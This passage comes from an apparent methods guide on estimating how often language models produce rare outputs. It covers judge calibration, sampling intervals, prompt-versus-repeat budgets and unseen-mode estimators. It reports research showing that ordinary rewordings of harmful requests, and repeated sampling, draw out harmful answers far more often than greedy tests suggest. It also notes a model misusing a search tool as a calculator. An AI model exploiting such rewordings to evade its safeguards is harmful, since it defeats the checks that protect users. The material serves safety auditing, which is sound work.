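The correction also assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on the calibration set as on the outputs under audit. Lee and colleagues show that if this holds, the calibration set can contain a much larger share of the mode than the model's own outputs do, which helps when natural examples are scarce. But the assumption can fail when the model changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured judges by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where specificity is $1-f$. A perfect judge scores 1, and one that does no better than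 chance scores 0. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. Reusing one model's calibration for both produced a confident estimate in the wrong direction. An auditor who compares a model before and after tuning should therefore calibrate the judge on both versions. A high score on Fiedler's measure isn't enough for rare modes, though, since the detector in the example scores 0.899 and its correction is still useless.

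### Reading what the detector flags, and some of what it doesn't

Human review of the flagged outputs avoids most of this. In the example, people read 1,090 outputs and confirm 90. This removes the false flags, so the estimate only needs correcting for misses. Dividing 90 by the sensitivity of 0.9 gives 100 in a million, with a standard error of about 10% if the sensitivity is known. If people had read 1,090 randomly chosen outputs instead, they would most likely have found none.

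*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) used a similar method to count pregnancies in police reports of road crashes. A first search narrowed the reports to a set in which 78% of the hits were genuine, and the Rogan–Gladen correction was stable on that set. According to the paper, a corrected count is meaningless at a prevalence near 1 in 1,000 unless specificity is nearly perfect.

Measuring sensitivity is harder because the misses are among the unflagged outputs, which nobody reads. A random check of 3,000 unflagged outputs would have about a 97% chance of finding none of the example's ten misses. Such a check does catch gross failures, however. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge of transaction chatbots that detected only about a fifth of the known defect patterns and flagged nothing in one set of conversations. If 1% of those conversations had been defective, a random check of 3,000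 would have found about 30 cases.

Auditors can find more failures with the same number of checks by oversampling suspicious outputs, then reweighting the results to estimate the overall rate. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) did this with 46,479 translated passages. It checked 3,000, oversampling those at high risk, and a panel of models found major errors in 6.9% of them. Weighting each risk group by its true size lowered the estimate to 2.9%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily version at Pinterest, where weighted sampling found 6 to 11 times as many violations for the same number of labels. Human reviewers also check a random part of each day's sample, and when the measured rate jumps, experts check the flagged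 items that contribute most to it.

An auditor can also test the judge's sensitivity with planted examples, by explicitly asking the model for 100 newt stories and counting how many the judge recognises. If it recognises 90, its sensitivity for such stories lies between about 82% and 95%. Its sensitivity for spontaneous stories may be lower, because stories written on request probably feature their newts more prominently.

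### What each source of prompts can represent

Logged conversations come closest to real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took ChatGPT conversations from users who had allowed it, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. These logs still leave out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software.

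Outsiders can rarely get such logs, but WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, is a partial substitute. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used it to estimate failure rates for three recent OpenAI models. Their estimates were on average within about a factor of three of the real rates, but the errors were about 37 times larger for failures tied to tools and multi-step tasks, which are rare in WildChat.

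Benchmarks are useful for comparing models and for finding out whether a behaviour can occur at all. They are a poor guide to how often it occurs because, as OpenAI points out, their makers choose prompts with particular failures in mind. Williams and colleagues compared simulated use with difficult prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Where a failure rate changed by at least half between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7 of 13.

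Generated prompts can fill gaps in the logs, such as a rare language or an unusual profession, but they represent only what their generator tends to write. An auditor who asks a model for 1,000 typical user requests is sampling from a second output distribution, which also has outputs it rarely produces.

Hardly any real users send near-empty prompts, but these prompts show what a model produces when nobody gives it a subject, so they help auditors discover modes they hadn't thought of. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, found that OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS mostly produced programming (27.1%) and mathematics (24.6%), while Llama's most frequent category was literary material, at 9.1%. Many outputs decayed into repeated phrases, so the definition of the mode has to cover broken text. Slightly fuller prompts are also useful. *From Simulation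 to Enaction* (2026) drew 50 replies to each of eight vague prompts and found that a tuned model covered fewer topics than its original version on every prompt.

### The same request in 25 other wordings

A prompt's wording matters as well as its subject. Angell and colleagues had the chatbot Grok-3 write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without telling it to get round a model's safeguards. They then estimated the probability that each version would get a harmful answer, by sampling from an altered model and correcting the result. For one request to Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimate was about 9 in 10 million for the original and 19% for the rewording most likely to get a harmful answer, some 200,000 times higher. For the same request, the estimate rose from about 1 in 10 million to 28% on Llama-3.1-8B, and from 2 in 10,000 to 45% on Qwen2.5-7B.

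These are the highest of 25 estimates, and picking the highest favours those that are too high by chance. Angell and colleagues therefore checked by plain sampling, with 100 answers per wording for 100 of the requests. The share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer was higher for the worst rewordings than for the originals, by more than chance can explain. It rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, from 11% to 61% for Llama and from 17% to 64% for Qwen.

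Some rewordings may have changed the request itself. At least one published example leaves out the user's stated intention to deceive, so a model could reasonably be more willing to answer it. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of wording alone should have people remove such cases first.

Testing a single wording can therefore give a badly misleading estimate of how often a request produces harmful answers. If users were equally likely to use the original or any of its 25 rewordings, Phi-4's average rate for the request above would be at least 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the rate for the original, even if the other 25 wordings never produced a harmful answer. An audit should include several wordings of each request, preferably ones that users have written, and report how widely the rates vary. The number of prompts and of repeats for each depends on the budget, which is discussed with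 plain counting.

### Settings, and what an interface hides

The audit record should include the temperature and truncation settings, since these can make a mode rare or remove it. It should also include the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's message), the exact model version and the sampling dates. The judge's version and instructions belong there too, because a change in the judge can look like a change in the model.

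Less obvious settings, such as the limit on text length, can also distort a count. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) capped texts at 2,048 tokens. GPT-5.4 Mini reached the cap in 4% to 16% of its texts, depending on the topic, and the other models did so in fewer than 0.5%. Because the cap cuts texts off, a count of how stories end would have missed far more of GPT-5.4 Mini's endings than of the other models'.

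The tools in the test environment can affect the estimate even more. One failure Williams and colleagues tracked was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a search tool as a calculator. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4 and later measured 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute the gap mainly to differences between their test environment and the real one.

An auditor with a model's weights (the numbers set in training) controls all these settings and can compute the probability of any text. An auditor working through an interface usually gets only finished replies, so has to count them and mostly can't use methods that alter the model or reweight its outputs. The provider may also update the model without notice. Sending the same batch of prompts at the start and end of the audit can help detect such updates. A filter may also replace a reply before the auditor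 sees it, in which case the results describe the whole service. Those results suit an audit of what users see, but not one of what the model would produce without the filter.

Most interfaces also hide the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Sheahan and Carroll repeated their comparison without showing the judge this reasoning, and the average error rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where the reasoning is often the best evidence of what the model had worked out.

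### A sample specification

This specification is for a hypothetical chatbot that the auditor can reach only through an interface.

| Item | Decision before sampling |
|---|---|
| Question | How often does the chatbot choose a newt when a user asks for a short animal story and names no animal? |
| Mode | The main animal is a newt. Young newts (efts) count. Other salamanders, and newts that appear only in passing, do not. |
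| Prompts | 500 different requests, drawn at random from logs whose users agreed to share them |
| Sample | 200 stories per request, 100,000 in all, with no early stopping |
| Settings | Temperature 1, no truncation, the provider's usual system prompt, a cap of 2,000 tokens, no tools; model version and dates on record |
| Detector | A model judge with fixed instructions and a fixed version; two people read every flagged story, and a third settles disagreements |
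| Detector checks | 200 newt stories written on request, to measure sensitivity, and 3,000 unflagged stories chosen at random |
| Unusable replies | Blocked, broken and cut-off replies form separate categories and stay in the total |
| Result | Confirmed newt stories as a share of all replies, with a confidence interval; the figure corrected for misses; the range of rates across requests |

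## Counting by plain sampling

Plain sampling starts once the mode, detector and prompts are fixed. The auditor draws independent outputs from the unaltered model and counts those the detector flags. The formulas below assume the detector makes no mistakes, since correcting for its errors is a separate step.

### The chance of at least one hit

Suppose each of $n$ draws has the same probability $p$ of being a hit, meaning an output in the mode, and no draw affects another. The number of hits $X$ then follows the binomial distribution:

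$$P(X = c) = \binom{n}{c}\, p^c (1-p)^{n-c}$$

The average number of hits is $np$, and for a rare mode the standard deviation is about $\sqrt{np}$. The chance of at least one hit is

$$P(X \ge 1) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A mode with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 10,000 draws. Raising that chance to 95% takes about 30,000 draws, and raising it to 99% takes about 46,000.

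Draws aren't independent if the provider stores replies and returns the same one twice, or if the program restarts from the same random seed. Greedy answers are an extreme case, because a second should repeat the first. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a greedy evaluation reports zero risk for a prompt whenever the greedy answer is safe, no matter how likely harm becomes over repeated random draws.

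### What zero hits show

An empty sample rules out high rates, because a high rate would probably have produced a hit. To find the 95% upper limit, set the chance of no hits to 5% and solve for $p$:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. No hits in 3,000 draws therefore puts the upper limit near 1 in 1,000. This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations without complications, credited the formula to Hanley, and gave it for samples of more than 30. A surgeon with no complications in 100 operations could still have a complication rate of 3%.

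The limit is the highest rate that fits the sample reasonably well, so it is a poor estimate of the true rate, which may be far lower or zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that such limits, chosen out of caution, can backfire when people reuse them in later calculations. Suppose an auditor draws 1,000 outputs for each of 300 prompts and finds no hits. Each prompt has an upper limit of 0.3%, so the average of the 300 limits is also 0.3%. But pooling all 300,000 draws gives an upper limit of 0.001% for the average rate over these prompts. The average of the separate limits is much higher because it assumes that every prompt has its highest plausible rate at once.

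Testing many prompts also makes it more likely that some limits will be wrong. A 95% limit can fail 5% of the time, so if the prompts' true rates were just above the limit, up to 15 of the 300 limits could be expected to fail. An auditor who wants 95% confidence that all 300 limits hold should replace 3 with the natural logarithm of 300/0.05, which is 8.7. This raises each prompt's limit to 0.87%.

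### Exact intervals and the number of draws

When there are hits, the Clopper–Pearson interval gives both a lower and an upper limit. For a 95% interval, the lower limit is the rate at which a count as high as the observed one, or higher, would occur 2.5% of the time. The upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would occur 2.5% of the time. Most statistics software computes them from the beta distribution. With $B(q; a, b)$ as the value below which a share $q$ of that distribution lies, the limits for $c$ hits are

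$$B(0.025;\; c,\; n-c+1) \quad\text{and}\quad B(0.975;\; c+1,\; n-c)$$

Ten hits in 10,000 draws give an estimate of 1 in 1,000 and an interval from about $4.8\times10^{-4}$ to $1.84\times10^{-3}$. Angell and colleagues use the same example in a footnote but give the upper limit as $1.8\times10^{-4}$, which must be a misprint because it is lower than the estimate.

| Hits in 10,000 draws | Estimate per 10,000 | 95% interval per 10,000 |
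|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.025 to 5.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 25 | 25 | 16 to 37 |
| 100 | 100 | 81 to 122 |

The limit for zero hits is 3.7 here, rather than 3, because a two-sided interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The familiar method of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors works badly for rare modes. For ten hits it gives 3.8 to 16.2, which is too low at both ends, and for zero hits it gives an interval of zero width.

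The relative error of an estimate depends almost entirely on the number of hits:

$$\frac{\text{standard error}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}$$

Estimating a mode's rate with a relative standard error of 20% requires about 25 hits. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about 250,000 draws, and reducing the error to 10% takes about a million. At a rate of 1 in a million, even the 20% error requires about 25 million draws. These large sample sizes are the main reason for methods that need fewer draws, such as sampling from an altered model and correcting the count.

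### Limits for graded scores

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn, 2024) applies limits of this kind to models trained to forget something. For yes-or-no results, it uses only the upper Clopper–Pearson limit, at 99% confidence, usually with 1,024 answers per question. In a test of a Llama-2 model trained to forget the Harry Potter books, an answer counted as a leak if it contained the question's keyword. The upper limit on the leak rate was above 10% for 38% of the questions, even though the model appeared from its greedy answers to have forgotten the books.

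With 1,024 answers, the upper limit exceeds 10% only if about 80 or more of them leak, so the model was leaking the answers to these questions at least about 8% of the time. A small sample can also produce a high upper limit, but this sample was large enough to rule that out.

For scores between 0 and 1, Scholten and colleagues use a limit that holds at every cut-off simultaneously. The probability that a new answer scores above $x$ is at most the share of sampled answers above $x$ plus

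$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted chance of error. An auditor can then choose the cut-off after seeing the data. But with 1,024 answers and $\alpha = 0.01$, $\varepsilon$ is 4.7 percentage points, so the limit is at least 4.7% even if no answer scores above the cut-off. The yes-or-no limit for the same empty sample is 0.45%. Getting $\varepsilon$ down to 1 in 10,000 would take 230 million answers, whereas the yes-or-no limit reaches that level with 46,000 answers and no hits. An auditor looking for a rare mode should therefore fix one cut-off in advance.

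They also tested three small models on 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, another collection of prompts for testing refusals. Judging the models by their greedy answers would again have underestimated how toxic their sampled answers were. All these experiments used top-p truncation at 0.9, so the limits apply to the truncated models and may not cover modes that full sampling would reach. The limits also apply only to the exact prompts tested, as Scholten and colleagues acknowledge.

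### Stopping early

An estimate can stop changing before an auditor has drawn enough samples to detect a rare failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found that estimates settle after roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt, and suggests stopping at that point to save money. That may work for common failures, but for a mode with a rate of 1 in 1,000, there is a 95% chance that the first 50 draws contain no hit, in which case the estimate stays at zero throughout.

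The same difficulty affects searches for failures that a short test misses. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) calls a failure hidden if it doesn't occur in the first five trials but does occur by the 25th. A prompt with a failure rate of about 8% is the most likely to show a hidden failure, with a chance of 53%. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance is only 2%. Most failures found this way will be moderately common.

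Stopping at the first hit causes a different error. If the hit comes on draw $N$, the natural estimate is $1/N$, but its average over many audits is

$$E\!\left[\frac{1}{N}\right] = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\ln\frac{1}{p}$$

At $p = 0.001$ this is 0.0069, so the method overstates the rate about sevenfold on average. Most audits are not that far off, since half get their first hit within about 693 draws and half later. The average is high because a few audits get a hit very early and report far too high a rate. The roughly 1% that get one within ten draws report a rate at least 100 times too high and account for about two fifths of the average.

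The simplest remedy is to choose the number of draws in advance and complete them all, whatever turns up. If the rate is so uncertain that no sensible number suggests itself, the auditor can instead choose a number of hits $r$, of at least two, and stop when the last of them arrives. The estimate is then

$$\hat{p} = \frac{r-1}{N-1}$$

The last draw is always a hit, because the auditor stops there, so the formula leaves it out of both counts. This makes the estimate correct on average. With $r = 25$, the relative error is about 20%, roughly the same as for a fixed sample with 25 expected hits, but the auditor doesn't need to guess the rate first. The estimate is still correct on average if the auditor sets a cap on the number of draws in advance. If the auditor reaches the cap before finding $r$ hits, the estimate is the ordinary share of hits.

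An auditor who stopped at the first hit can still report an interval for the rate. A first hit on draw 1,000 is consistent with any rate from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 270.

### The chance of a hit in several draws

Sometimes the auditor cares about the chance that a mode appears at least once in $k$ draws, for instance because users tend to retry a prompt. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, needed this to score Codex, an OpenAI model that writes programs. Codex solved 28.8% of a set of programming problems with one attempt each, and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. To estimate the chance of success within $k$ attempts, they generated $n = 200$ programs per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones and calculated

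$$1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of groups with no hit among all groups of $k$ outputs that can be drawn from the $n$ in the sample. The formula thus uses every such group within the one large sample as a small sample.

With 2 hits in 1,000 draws and $k = 100$, the fraction is $\frac{900}{1000}\times\frac{899}{999}$, or 0.81, so the estimated chance of at least one hit in 100 draws is 19.0%. Putting the observed rate of 0.002 into $1-(1-p)^k$ gives 18.1%. The difference is small here, but Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut is biased low. The curve flattens as $p$ rises, so samples with too many hits raise the result less than samples with too few lower it. If the true rate is 1% and the auditor uses 100 draws to estimate the chance of at least one hit in 100 draws, the right answer is 63%, but the shortcut averages about 47%.

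In that last case, the unbiased formula gives 100% if there was any hit and 0% if there was none. Its estimates average 63% over many audits but are useless in any one of them, so $n$ should be much larger than $k$. Even the 19% estimate is very uncertain. The exact interval for 2 hits in 1,000 draws is about 0.24 to 7.2 per 1,000, so the chance of a hit in 100 draws could be anywhere from 2% to just over 50%. The formula also doesn't work when $k$ is larger than $n$, so predicting what happens over a million draws requires other methods.

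### More prompts or more repeats

So far, every draw has had the same chance of a hit. In an audit of many prompts, the chance usually varies by prompt, and the auditor must choose between sampling more prompts and repeating each one more times. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 produces the mode 10% of the time and the others never do. The average rate is 1 in 10,000, and the auditor can make 10,000 draws.

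| Design | Chance of a hit if one prompt in 1,000 has all the risk | Chance of a hit if every prompt has the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 prompts, 1 draw each | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 prompts, 10 draws each | 48% | 63% |
| 100 prompts, 100 draws each | 10% | 63% |
| 10 prompts, 1,000 draws each | 1% | 63% |

All the designs produce one hit on average. But with ten prompts and concentrated risk, about 1% of audits include a risky prompt and get about 100 hits from it, while the other 99% get none.

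Repeating a prompt gives more information about that prompt but none about the prompts left out of the sample. With $m$ prompts and $R$ draws of each, the variance of the estimated average rate is

$$\frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{w}{mR}$$

Here $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the true rates between prompts, and $w$ is the average variance of a single draw around its own prompt's rate. Raising $R$ shrinks only the second term. In the example, the standard error with ten prompts is about ten times as large as with 10,000 prompts, so the 10,000 draws from ten prompts give about the same precision as 100 draws that each use a fresh prompt.

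If 10,000 draws from ten prompts produce no hits, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the average hit rate for those prompts at 3 in 10,000. This result barely constrains the rate across all traffic, because ten harmless prompts are compatible with as many as 26% of all prompts being risky.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes clustered standard errors, which allow for scores that vary together within a group. The method starts with the ordinary variance and adds the products of the deviations from the average for every pair of scores in the same group. An auditor can treat all the draws from one prompt as a group, which widens the error bar when hits come mostly from a few prompts. But if the sample contains no hits, every deviation is zero, and so is the standard error. An auditor can't use the method to detect a risky prompt that was never sampled.

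Repeats can still make sense when good prompts are expensive. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) works out the best number of repeats for tests of programming ability. If a new problem costs $c_p$ and one generated answer costs $c_g$, the best number is

$$R^* = \sqrt{\frac{w}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_g}}$$

In its data, $w/\sigma_b^2$ was 0.28, so repeats became worthwhile once a problem cost more than about 3.5 answers. This threshold doesn't apply to rare modes. In the example above, the ratio is 9 because even the risky prompt produces the mode in only one draw out of ten. If writing and checking a new prompt costs as much as 100 answers, the best design uses about 30 draws per prompt, compared with about five for the programming tests.

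Other work on dividing budgets also mostly concerns average scores. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where differences between questions caused about 80% of the variance. Asking each question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a plan that added new questions first and new wordings once the questions ran out. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses disagreement between repeats to tighten the confidence interval. On a programming benchmark with 1,100 outputs per model configuration, its intervals were narrower than those from uniform random sampling in 15 of 16 configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. When a mode is rare, a few repeats of a prompt will nearly always agree because they all miss it, so their agreement is weak evidence of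 how often the prompt produces it.

An auditor who wants the average rate and can easily get more prompts should usually sample one output from each of many prompts. If a prompt produces a hit, sampling it 100 more times will show whether its rate is closer to 10% or 1 in 10,000. The auditor should leave those extra samples out of the average, because they chose that prompt for its hit.

### Ten thousand answers to each request

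Of the experiments described so far, Angell and colleagues' found the largest jump from repeated sampling. They drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. If the judge's false-flag rate is the same for every model and request, Olmo-3-7B's result limits that rate to about 1 in 50,000. The last column of the table applies that limit to all five models.

| Model | Greedy answer harmful | At least one of 10,000 answers flagged | Share that false flags cannot explain |
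|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 56% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 11% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 0% |

The result for Llama-3.1-8B hardly changes, but more than half of Phi-4's could disappear.

But the judge may not be equally reliable on every model. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 7,400 of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, that would produce the model's 74.0% even if none of the answers were harmful. The judge's published accuracy doesn't rule this out. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), which introduced the judge, reports an average score of 0.035 for answers that people rated completely harmless. Angell and colleagues counted scores of 0.75 or more, so that average would allow up to 4.7% of harmless answers to be flagged, which is hundreds of times higher than 1 in 7,400.

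Their smaller experiment, with 100 answers to each of 100 requests, is better evidence. If all the flags were false, occurring at a rate of 1 in 7,400 and spread evenly across requests, about one of the 100 requests would have had a flagged answer from Llama-3.1-8B. Instead, 11 did. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same reasoning predicts one, and the actual number was 17. Some requests clearly get flagged far more often than others, as they would if the model's real rates differed. The judge could still be repeating the same mistake on certain requests, for example when a refusal goes on to discuss the subject.

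Human readers could settle this with fairly little work, because the claim for Llama-3.1-8B needs only one genuine harmful answer for each of about 232 requests. They wouldn't have to read all 3.13 million answers. A second automatic judge would take even less work, but agreement between judges is hard to interpret when harmful answers are so rare. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* scored its answers with two automatic judges. Under one safety prompt, the judges agreed on nearly every answer, but their agreement was noticeably lower on a measure that corrects for chance.

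Angell and colleagues also report that repeated sampling reversed a ranking. According to their text, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B on greedy answers but less safe after 1,000 samples per request, although their table gives both models the same greedy rate of 1.6%. A reversal is plausible, since it would occur if Qwen gave unsafe answers fairly often on a few requests while Llama gave them rarely on many. The counts after 100 answers fit this pattern, with 17 requests flagged for Qwen and 11 for Llama, though the gap is small enough to be chance. The ranking after 10,000 answers is also more sensitive to the judge's errors than the overall rise is. If the judge wrongly flagged just 1 in 30,000 more of Llama's answers than of Qwen's, that would account for the entire difference between Qwen's 63.9% and Llama's 74.0%.

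## Estimating what has not yet appeared

Plain counting requires a mode named in advance, because the detector must be set up to recognize it. An auditor with no mode in mind can instead sort all the outputs into modes and count how many times each one appeared. The modes that appeared only once or twice are the best guide to those that have not appeared.

### The Good–Turing estimate of missing mass

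If $f_1$ modes appear exactly once in a sample of $n$ outputs, the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is $f_1/n$. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's.

To see why it works, set one output aside and check whether its mode appears among the other $n-1$. If the mode is absent, the output would have been a new discovery, and this happens exactly when the mode appears once in the full sample. Repeating the check for every output gives $f_1$ discoveries in $n$ tries. The algebra agrees. A mode of probability $p_x$ is missing from $n$ draws with probability $(1-p_x)^n$, so the average missing mass $M_n$ and the average estimate are

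$$E[M_n]=\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^n \qquad E\!\left[\frac{f_1}{n}\right]=\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}=E[M_{n-1}]$$

On average, then, the estimate is exactly right for a sample one output smaller and very slightly too high for the actual sample. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *How Much Is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that adding terms for $f_2$, $f_3$ and so on removes nearly all of this bias but makes the estimate far too erratic. They then used a search algorithm to find better combinations of terms. When there were at least as many samples as modes, the estimators it found beat Good–Turing in over 93% of runs, with a mean squared error about 80% as large. The simple Good–Turing formula is good enough for most audits.

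For example, an auditor might sample $n=1{,}000$ outputs and find 62 modes, of which $f_1=20$ appear once and $f_2=8$ appear twice. The estimated missing mass is 20/1,000, or 2%, so about one in 50 further outputs should belong to a mode the auditor hasn't seen. If the counts of different modes vary independently, the standard error is about $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/n$, or 0.6 percentage points, which gives a rough 95% range of 0.8% to 3.2%. Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian (2017), in *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*, derive intervals from the observed counts that don't rely on the sample being very large.

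The estimate is reliable only when there are many rare modes to average over. The toy model of animal stories has only two, otters and newts. Over many samples of 1,000 stories, the average estimate matches the average missing mass, but the estimate from a single sample can be far off. When both animals are absent, 0.1% is missing and the estimate is nearly always zero. When exactly one otter story appears, the estimate is at least 0.1%, although the missing mass is at most 0.01%, the newts' share.

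A sample with no singletons (modes seen once) can still be missing modes. By the rule of three, a mode with a probability of 0.3% has about a 5% chance of being absent from 1,000 outputs.

### Why no estimator works for every distribution

In a model where each mode is half as probable as the one before, a large sample contains about 1.4 singletons on average, regardless of its size. Because the auditor estimates the missing mass from the singletons, drawing more outputs shrinks the missing mass but not the relative error of the estimate. With a heavy tail, where the probabilities fall off slowly, roughly as a power law, the number of singletons grows with the sample and the relative error shrinks.

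Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) proved in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no estimator avoids this problem for all distributions. Their proof compares two distributions that split a small block of probability between two outcomes. One gives a quarter of the block to the first outcome and three quarters to the second, and the other does the reverse. All rarer outcomes together have the probability of one more block. If a sample contains the first outcome but neither the second nor anything rarer, the missing mass is 1.75 blocks under one distribution and 1.25 under the other. Any estimator returns the same number for both because the sample is the same, so it must be wrong about at least one.

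They show that such samples occur with a probability that stays above a fixed minimum as the sample grows. That minimum is only 2 in 10,000, and the theorem guarantees only that the relative error exceeds 0.01% slightly more than 0.01% of the time, though they did not seriously try to improve these numbers. The theorem therefore rules out a universal guarantee but does not rule out useful estimates in practice. It also applies only to relative error. The absolute error of Good–Turing shrinks for every distribution, roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so an auditor can establish that the missing mass is below 5% much more easily than determine whether it is one or two in a million.

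### A lower bound on the number of unseen modes

The missing mass doesn't show how many modes share it. The Chao1 formula, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a lower bound on the number of unseen modes, $f_0$:

$$f_0 \ge \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

It follows from a standard inequality. Let $\lambda_x = np_x$ be the expected count of mode $x$. For rare modes, the expected numbers seen zero, one and two times are close to

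$$f_0=\sum_x e^{-\lambda_x} \qquad f_1=\sum_x \lambda_x e^{-\lambda_x} \qquad f_2=\tfrac12\sum_x \lambda_x^2 e^{-\lambda_x}$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the middle sum is at most $f_0$ times $2f_2$, and rearranging gives the bound. The two sides are equal only when all the rare modes have the same probability. The bound holds for the expected counts but only approximately for the observed $f_1$ and $f_2$, which vary by chance.

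In the sample of 1,000 outputs, the formula gives $20^2/(2\times 8) = 25$ unseen modes. The model should therefore have at least 87 modes, counting the 62 already seen. If no mode appears exactly twice, the formula divides by zero. A common variant, $f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$, avoids this and gives 21 here.

The estimate is only a lower bound, because models with very different numbers of modes can produce these same counts on average. For example, hypothetical model A has 31 common modes and 56 rare ones with a probability of 0.08% each. Hypothetical model B has 13 common modes, 36 with a probability of 0.3% each, and 14,700 with a probability of one in a million each.

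| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Modes seen in 1,000 outputs | 62 | 62 |
| Seen once | 20 | 20 |
| Seen twice | 8 | 8 |
| Missing mass | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Modes still unseen | 25 | about 14,700 |
| New modes in the next 1,000 outputs | 14 | 16 |
| New modes in the next 100,000 outputs | 25 | about 1,400 |

Good–Turing is right about both models, while Chao1 is right about A and almost 600 times too low for B. An auditor could probably tell the two models apart by the number of modes seen three times, which is about 2 for A and 8 for B. But if Model A also had 100,000 modes, each with a probability of one in a billion, they would add an average of only 0.1 singletons per sample, and the auditor could not detect them from the counts. An auditor therefore cannot put an upper limit on the number of modes without assuming how rare a mode can be.

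Grouping errors can also mislead. If the auditor's grouping method wrongly treats ten reworded outputs as ten separate modes, $f_1$ rises from 20 to 30. The estimated missing mass rises to 3%, and the Chao1 bound more than doubles, to 56. A method that separates outputs slightly too finely therefore makes a model look much more varied than it is.

### How far a sample can predict the next one

In the early 1940s, after two years of trapping butterflies in Malaya, the naturalist Alexander Corbet asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would catch in another two years. Corbet had caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, 24 four times, and so on. Good and Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with the alternating sum $118-74+44-24+\dots$, which gives an estimate of 75 new species.

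For $t$ times as many further draws as the original sample, the expected number of new modes is the sum over all modes of $e^{-\lambda_x}(1-e^{-t\lambda_x})$, the chance of missing the mode at first and then finding it. Writing the second factor as a series in $t\lambda_x$ turns the sum into the Good–Toulmin estimator:

$$U(t) = t f_1 - t^2 f_2 + t^3 f_3 - \dots$$

The estimator works well up to $t = 1$, which doubles the sample. Beyond that, the powers of $t$ multiply the chance variation in the later counts until the estimate is useless. At $t = 10$, a single mode seen six times changes the estimate by a million.

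Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, cut the sum off at a random point and average over the possible cut-offs, so that errors of opposite sign largely cancel. They prove that this predicts new modes reliably up to a $t$ proportional to the logarithm of $n$, and that no method can do better for every distribution. They measure error as the mean squared error divided by $(nt)^2$, which is at most 0.25 if one always guesses $nt/2$. If the unknown constant in their best guarantee is about 1, the guaranteed error for a sample of 1,000 rises to 0.25 at $t \approx 8$. Multiplying the sample size by 600 only raises that $t$ to about 16.

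Going further takes an assumption about the tail. Eriksson (2026), in *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited*, assumes a power law, estimates its exponent as $\hat\alpha = f_1/K$, where $K$ is the number of modes seen, and predicts

$$K\left((1+t)^{\hat\alpha}-1\right)$$

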